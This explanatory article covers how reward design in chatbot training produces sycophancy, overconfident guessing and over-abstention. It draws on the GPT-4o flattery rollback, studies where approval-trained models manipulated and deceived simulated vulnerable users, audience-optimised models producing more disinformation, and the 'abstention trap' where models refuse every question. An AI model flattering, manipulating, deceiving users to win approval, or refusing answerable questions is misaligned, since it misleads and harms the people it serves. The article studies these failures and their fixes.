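In bridging-based ranking, a post's rank depends on who approves of it as well as how many people do. Suppose half of a site's users lean left and half lean right. One post pleases 90 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right, while another pleases 48 per cent of each. The first has the higher average approval, 50 per cent against 48. If the site multiplies the two shares instead of averaging them, the first post scores 0.09 and the second 0.23, so the second ranks higher.

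X uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, which are corrections that users write for misleading posts. The software models each user's rating of a note as

rating ≈ μ + b_user + b_note + f_user × f_note.

Here μ is the average rating and b_user is how generous the rater tends to be. The software uses the ratings to place users and notes on a spectrum, f, so the last term accounts for approval that comes from the rater and the note being on the same side. b_note is the approval that remains, and X shows a note only if it is high.

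Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, but by only about 12 per cent over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing happens before the note arrives. This is evidence that the selected notes reduce sharing, but it doesn't show what would happen if a company ranked a whole feed the way these notes are selected.

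*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports another field test, in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people, without the company's help, for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes down the feed warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled feelings by a similar amount. The effect is small, but the intervention was also small.

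### Turning ratings into a reward model

Chatbot developers usually collect comparisons. A rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than giving consistent marks out of ten. The developers then train a reward model to give each reply a score r that predicts these choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

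P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises A's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88 per cent. Training minimises the average of −log P over the raters' choices, which is the log loss used for ordinary predictions. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 means that a reply should usually beat one with a score of 1, not that it is good.

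Next, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to earn high scores. Too much of this training can make replies worse, as Gao and colleagues found, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ].

Here π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from it. If training makes a reply ten times as probable, the penalty reduces the reward for that reply by β × log 10 ≈ 2.3β. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

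The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. This can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose two replies are equally accurate but one agrees with the user, and raters choose the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time. Its reward is then higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the starting model gives the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58, so the chatbot gives it 98 per cent of the time.

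With β = 1, the chatbot would give the agreeable reply 60 per cent of the time, as often as the raters chose it. But the penalty applies equally to every kind of change, so the chatbot would also learn less from the raters' preference for accurate replies.

### Length, confidence and agreement

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict raters' choices, including their preference for long, confident or agreeable replies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for such biases in five reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking.

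Each school maths question in the length test had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer almost three times as long. The oldest reward model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when the two answers were of similar length, but it often picked the correct answer when it was padded. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and those models penalised long answers even when they were correct.

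To test the effect of confidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some answers. Adding it to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

The test for agreement used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly on its own. The researchers added a wrong suggestion to the user's message and checked whether the model then favoured the wrong answer. The best of the five models did so 24 per cent of the time, and the worst did so 63 per cent of the time. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

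Fein and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. Before a reward model computes its score, it represents the reply as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for padded answers and for concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to get a direction p. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

h_new = h − α(p·h)p.

With α = 1, this removes the whole component. They did the same for expressions of confidence. The table shows results at α = 1.

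| Measure | Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | Oldest model (DeBERTa) | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness | Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness | Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy on a general test, after the length repair | Average of five | 70.1% | 69.3% |
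| Accuracy of the top-scoring of 64 maths answers, after the length repair | Average of five | 62.1% | 62.8% |

The repair reduced accuracy only slightly, but it harmed Skywork-Llama-8B (third row). That model already gave confident answers higher scores mainly when they were correct, and the repair removed some of that useful information. At half strength (α = 0.5), the correlation stayed at 0.35. A developer would therefore need to tune the repair for each reward model.

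Adjusting the reward model did not fix sycophancy. When the researchers made a reward model less likely to accept users' wrong suggestions, it also became less likely to accept correct ones, or got worse in other ways. Accuracy requires agreeing with users when they are right, so developers can't simply remove agreement as they might remove padding.

Fein and colleagues used mostly questions with checkable answers and did not train any chatbots on these reward models. Their results show which replies the reward models score higher, but not to what extent a chatbot trained on those scores would produce such replies.

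### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

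OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the later, more detailed account, OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

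A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With all the weight on the main reward, the honest reply wins. If the thumbs reward gets 40 per cent of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering reply wins whenever the thumbs reward has more than a third of the weight.

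OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and launched the new version.

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These reflect much the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged, so a more flattering model would probably do well on the test. To find a fault in a reward, developers need a test that measures something else, such as whether the model changes a correct answer when a user objects.

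OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It didn't report how much any of these measures reduced sycophancy.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky. Thumbs-down clicks are easier to defend. OpenAI says they usually mean that something went wrong, so staff could use them to find and examine bad replies without training the model to seek approval.

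### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

The withdrawn update was unusually bad, but other chatbots also tend to take the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including an earlier version of GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. They compared the models' replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice with those of Reddit users and advice columnists. A language model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed or rejected what the person had done or planned to do.

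According to the paper, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Press reports disagree on whether this is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. For the advice requests, a table in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues shows that it is a gap in percentage points. Humans endorsed the action 39.1 per cent of the time and the models 87.4 per cent on average, a difference of 48 points. A relative increase of 49 per cent would have put the models at 58 per cent.

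These rates leave out replies that took no explicit stance, which were the majority for both humans and models. Across all replies, humans endorsed the action 12 per cent of the time and the models about 25 per cent. The difference was larger for explicit rejection, which appeared in 19 per cent of human replies and about 3 per cent of model replies.

A second set had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. The researchers chose only posts whose top comment blamed the writer, so the human endorsement rate was zero. The models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. In one example, someone had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up.

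The third set had 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as deception and forging a signature. Of the models' replies that took a stance, 47 per cent on average were endorsements, ranging from 22 per cent for a Qwen model to 71 per cent for DeepSeek's. This set had no human baseline, but the wide range suggests that developers' choices matter.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute, such as one over a pregnancy announced at a family Christmas three weeks after the host's miscarriage. They then read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third experiment, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot. The table shows the effect of support compared with criticism, on a scale from 1 to 7.

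| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person in the imagined disputes, 75 per cent of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read support. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label made a significant difference to people's judgments, so two easy fixes, making a chatbot less friendly and reminding people that it is a machine, seem unlikely to help.

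People rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were 13 per cent more inclined to return with similar questions. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would therefore be training it to make people less willing to apologise.

However, the critical chatbot in the live chats was not neutral. The preprint reproduces its instructions, which were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Because the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous conflicts, some people were scolded undeservedly. The experiment shows that one-sided replies affect people, but not how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from scolding. It also can't show that people would prefer flattery to a fair hearing. And it measured intentions right after a chat, while people might actually apologize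 days later or not at all.

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as mild approval. A chatbot that asked what the other person might say would have been a useful comparison, especially since the supportive chatbot rarely mentioned that person's view.

They doubt that companies will fix the problem on their own, because flattery brings users back, and they propose audits before release. Some legislatures have begun to regulate companion chatbots and addictive design. Time spent chatting may be an even worse reward than ratings. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations went on longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is only a correlation, since long conversations may also give a chatbot more chances to endorse a delusion.

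### Training for approval, sales and warmth

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' approval. They trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking tickets. The model learned to manipulate and deceive these users. In one conversation, it encouraged a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the working week.

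When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model also learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. A chatbot can do this because it sees what each user writes and can adapt its reply. If manipulation raised the average rating among that 2 per cent from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall average would rise by only 0.008, but training would still reinforce manipulation in each of those conversations.

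Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, mixing ordinary safety training into the process and having another language model remove bad conversations from the training data. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filtering model didn't catch. The experiment used simulated users, who may be easier to fool than real ones, so it doesn't show how common such manipulation would be in practice.

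Approval can also come from customers or voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences and compared them with the same models before training.

| Task | Gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Attracting attention on social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

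All of these are relative changes. If 2 per cent of a model's social media posts had contained disinformation before training, an increase of 188.6 per cent would take the share to just under 6 per cent. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but these evidently weren't enough. Because language models played the audience, the gains may not be the same size with people.

Even a reasonable-sounding target such as warmth can reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on replies rewritten in a warmer style. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to confirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the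 user sounded sad.

Training the models to sound cold did not have the same effect, so retraining in itself probably didn't cause the errors. The study taught warmth with rewritten examples rather than ratings, so training on approval isn't the only way to produce this fault.

The clinic might want its assistant to sound warmer with worried patients. The warm models in the study did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so the clinic could not rely on those benchmarks to reveal a problem. It would have to test the assistant on messages from patients who are upset and mistaken, such as a frightened man who is sure that his chest pain is only indigestion.

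## Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

A computer can check answers to factual questions against a key, and flattery earns nothing, so these questions seem safer to train on than ratings. Most developers use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a confident mistake.

Suppose a model is certain to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it gets 60 + 12 = 72 right and 28 wrong on average. If it abstains (declines to answer) on those 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong. The better choice depends on how many points the grader deducts for each wrong answer.

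| Penalty per error | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 60 |
| 1 | 44 | 60 |
| 3 | −12 | 60 |

Let L be the penalty and p the chance that an answer is right. Answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), and abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

The threshold t is 0.5 for a penalty L of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. A very small penalty changes little. In the example, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining until L exceeds 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. With no penalty, t is 0, so any chance of being right makes guessing better than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that under binary grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

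### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech use this incentive to explain why hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) persist. They think many hallucinations originate earlier, when a model learns to predict the next word.

Suppose the training text contains no errors and gives some people's birthdays hundreds of times and others only once, in an obituary. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared. The model has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", but it has no information about which date is right for a person whose birthday never appeared. If it gives dates for such people as often as the training text does, nearly all of them will be wrong.

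For facts of this kind, which follow no pattern, the theorem says that with at least 99 per cent probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. If s is 20 per cent, N is a billion and δ is 0, the model gets at least 19 per cent of birthdays wrong. The proof, in the paper's supplement, uses the fact that the training data contain no information about an unseen fact, so the model's odds of being right are the same as if the correct answer were chosen at random after training.

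A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ, the measure of miscalibration, would be large. Later training can therefore remove hallucinations the theorem predicts if developers reward the model for avoiding them. The theorem also doesn't cover every hallucination. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these facts poorly.

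### What benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model marks replies to real users' requests out of 10. The model is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so even there a made-up answer can score higher than an honest "I don't know".

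Right-or-wrong grading can affect which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini would rank first under any penalty above about 0.08 points per error.

No single penalty suits every setting. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. They propose "open rubric" questions, in which the model is given the grading rules for errors and abstentions. The rules might deduct 3 points for an error, or they might give 75 per cent credit for abstaining. Under the second rule, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25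 gives 1, 0 and −3, which are the scores under the first rule, so the two rules create the same incentive.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores with and without this check.

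| Model | Ordinary question, accuracy | Told to guess, accuracy | Told that errors cost 1, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On ordinary questions, the check lowered every model's accuracy. The published scores show that, for every 100 questions, it removed about 7 of GPT-5's correct answers and 30 of its wrong ones. Accuracy counts only the 7 lost correct answers, so the check looks harmful. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-5 loses about 7 points and gains about 30, so its score rises by about 23.

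The check helped all four models even when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 to answers to ordinary questions, which didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also lets the model decide when to guess. This raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check.

The gains in the "told to guess" column are less impressive because the model was told not to abstain there, so the check led it to choose the better of its two answers. That might have raised accuracy on ordinary questions too.

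At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, answering made sense only above 75 per cent confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were right. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. The researchers ran these tests in February 2026 with default settings, so newer models may be less overconfident.

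### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can also put the penalty into the training reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its training method samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Suppose a group has two responses, a wrong answer and an "I don't know". If everything except a correct answer gets −1, they tie and the model learns nothing from them. If abstaining gets 0 instead, it scores above the group's average of −0.5, so training makes abstaining more likely. When the other response is a correct answer, which gets 1, abstaining scores below the average of 0.5, so training makes it less likely.

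Wei and colleagues trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the average over the four sets for the larger model, Llama 3.1, when it could use retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
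| +1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| +1, 0 or −1 (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with right-or-wrong training, TruthRL produced about 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The trained model also did slightly better than the untrained one on school maths problems, which were outside its training. An earlier method, which uses "I don't know" as the label for questions the model never gets right in 256 attempts, made the model abstain on 91 per cent of the maths problems, even though the untrained model had solved 83 per cent of the full set.

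Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining and concluded that 0 was best. But they scored the results as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which, like the reward, deducts 1 point for each error. With +0.5 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward only when p − (1 − p) > 0.5, or above 75 per cent confidence. That is also the right threshold when an error loses 3 points and abstaining scores 0. On CRAG, the model trained this way got 50.5 per cent right and 15.8 per cent wrong, compared with 56.6 and 19.4 per cent for the standard version. At a penalty of 3 per error, it would score 3.1 per 100 questions and the standard version −1.6. A developer who knows how harmful an error is, relative to the benefit of a correct answer, should therefore set the abstention reward to match.

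### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that reports its confidence can serve several settings, because each user can choose a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence q. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

v − (q − v)²,

where v is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The second term is the Brier score, the squared error that makes honest probabilities the best report. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports q = p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

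Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from some questions to make them much harder. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the share correct. The average gap was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with ordinary training, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1 and 63.0 per cent). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.40 before either kind of training. In a separate experiment with maths problems, RLCR reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10.

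In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first put a random abstention threshold t in each training prompt and scored the response against it. The model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was, and too often when errors carried no penalty.

They then asked the model for a confidence p with every answer and calculated what it would have earned at every possible threshold. An answer goes out when t is at most p, and the model abstains when t is higher. For a given t, rescaling the usual scores gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. A response that goes out therefore earns 2v − 1. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average reward is

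∫₀ᵖ (2v − 1) dt + ∫ₚ¹ (2t − 1) dt = (2v − 1)p + (p − p²) = 2pv − p².

Since v is 0 or 1, v² = v, and this equals v − (p − v)², the RLCR reward. The two groups reached the same formula from different starting points. In practice, the Brier term suits a developer who has no idea which threshold users will choose. A developer who expects mostly cautious users can give high thresholds more weight in the average.

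Wu and colleagues used this reward to train a model with 4 billion parameters on maths problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on SimpleQA. In the table, AUROC measures how well the stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Test | Model | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Right-or-wrong training | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
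| BeyondAIME | Threshold-averaged training | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| SimpleQA | Before training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| SimpleQA | Threshold-averaged training | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On maths, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, although it solved far fewer problems. Some of this skill carried over to factual questions. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration on SimpleQA as on par with that of leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this mainly shows that those models were poorly calibrated there too. An error of 0.46 means that stated confidence was badly wrong, and a model that is right 6 per cent of the time should rarely express high confidence.

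### When answering wrongly pays

Damani and colleagues warned that some combinations of correctness and confidence rewards favour wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that this happens in training.

Suppose a developer doubles the weight of the squared error, so that the reward is v − 2(q − v)². If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below a half. With a 30 per cent chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.12. If the model instead writes "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, the grader marks the answer wrong but the confidence is accurate, so the reward is 0, which is higher than the expected reward for trying.

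Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on several such rewards. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions from which they removed two passages at random. The harder questions lack one or both of the relevant passages.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
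| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the squared error in the reward lowered accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up mainly where its chances are poor. Log loss lowered accuracy more because it makes giving up worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below about 65 per cent. The effects differed on other data. Doubling the squared error barely lowered accuracy on one set of maths problems, but on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even on the easy problems.

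A developer can check for this fault before training. If reporting confidence honestly already maximizes the expected reward, the developer only needs to compare a correct answer with a wrong one, both given with zero confidence. The correct answer must score at least as high as the wrong one. When the reward is correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared error of the confidence, both answers score 0, so the reward passes. When the squared error is doubled, the correct answer scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the wrong one scores 0, so the reward fails.

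Rewards that average over thresholds pass no matter how the developer weights the thresholds. At zero confidence, the model abstains at every threshold above zero, so correct and wrong answers earn the same reward. Log loss passes if the developer scales it down and limits how extreme the confidence can be. Tan and colleagues scaled it by 1/ln 202, which passes for confidences above 1/203, and the model was as accurate as one trained only on correctness.

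A reward that passes the check doesn't favour giving up, but training can still go wrong in other ways. One reward that passed, a hybrid of squared error and log loss, gave 33 per cent accuracy on the easy problems in one maths set, compared with 53 per cent for a reward for correctness alone.

### Learning to refuse everything

Rewards for abstention can also make a model decline questions it could answer. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which models trained with fixed rewards for correct, wrong and abstaining responses often end up abstaining on every question. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only errors and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining looks like the better choice.

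*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that almost always abstains may have trouble learning to answer again. Let a be the chance that the model answers and m the average score of an answer. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, and the expected score changes with them at a rate of a(1 − a)m. This rate falls from 0.25m when a is 0.5 to about 0.01m when a is 0.01, so the model barely learns from the few answers it still gives. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model contains the same factor, a(1 − a), so its pull back toward that model also weakens.

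Training on hard questions can make a model stop answering easy ones, because its general tendency to answer affects both. Che and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of trivia questions where answering every question lost points on average. They tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median chance of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, although the model was right at least 94 per cent of the time when forced to answer. When they removed the rewards for the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model recovered after more than 6,000 steps, but they ran that experiment only once.

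Training can also change the effective penalty. Many training methods divide each score by the spread of scores in its group. In a group of 16 with one wrong answer and 15 abstentions, the wrong answer's adjusted score is −√15 ≈ −3.9 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Once answers are rare, every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the model learns to answer whenever its confidence is above 50 per cent, even if the developer wanted a threshold of 90 per cent.

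TruthRL avoided total refusal, and Che and colleagues suggest this may be because answering gained points on average in its training data. That explanation is plausible for the runs with retrieved documents but fits less well for those without them. In the runs without documents, right-or-wrong training gave one model an accuracy of only 35.3 per cent on CRAG, so answering everything would have lost points. Yet the model trained with TruthRL still answered about a third of the questions. Its caution reduced its correct answers to 24.9 per cent of all questions, about ten fewer per 100 than with right-or-wrong training.

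*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes adjusting the reward for abstaining to the model's estimated chance of answering each question correctly. If the model gets a question right 80 per cent of the time, the reward for abstaining is 0.2. A further correction raises the reward when the model abstains too little overall and lowers it when the model abstains too much.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only once the system is in use. Their reward is close to RLCR's but gives correctness more weight than the squared error. If the model reports its true chance p of being correct, equal weights give an expected reward of p², which hardly changes when p is near 0, so the model gains little from improving on its hardest questions. Doubling the weight on correctness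 makes the expected reward p + p², up to a constant, which rises noticeably with p even near 0. In their tests, this training raised both accuracy and the share of questions answered, though they read the confidence from the model's internal state and didn't test confidence stated in words.

### Unknown stakes and remaining errors

Users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *TIAR* (2026) criticises behaviourally calibrated training for requiring a risk score from the user, and instead adapts abstention to the difficulty of each question. But difficulty doesn't determine how much harm an error can do. A patient may ask her clinic's assistant when the clinic opens on Saturday and whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. The model may be equally sure of both answers, but only a wrong answer about ibuprofen could put her in hospital.

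If a model reports its confidence, the clinic can decide how high that confidence must be before an answer is used. It could require 0.7 for questions about opening hours and 0.99 for questions about medicines. Someone still has to sort the questions by risk, and a model trained mostly on low-risk questions may be poorly calibrated on the dangerous ones.

Even a well-calibrated model can give wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could be wrong every time and still have no calibration error, if it always stated a confidence of 0. If the clinic sends 1,000 replies with a calibrated confidence of 0.9, about 100 of them will be wrong, and the score won't show which. Checking a model against itself also leaves errors. In the SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5 still got about 14 per cent of the ordinary questions wrong after the check, perhaps because it sometimes made the same mistake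 twice.

All these rewards also depend on a grader that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Tan and colleagues leave partly correct answers to future research, but such answers are common outside quizzes. If the assistant names the right medicine but omits a dangerous interaction, neither 1 nor 0 is a sensible grade.

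## Checklists as rewards for professional advice

Developers often use a rubric, a checklist of criteria, to give partly correct advice a partial score. For each question, a person or a language model lists the criteria a good answer should meet and gives each one a weight. A separate language model, the judge, then reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The model writing the answer does not see the checklist, whereas in Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric questions it does.

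The usual reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. Developers often leave these out of the bottom sum, so that a flawless answer scores 1.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

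| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 |
| Shows the calculation before adjusting the dose for safety | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results correctly | 3 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of acidity | 2 |
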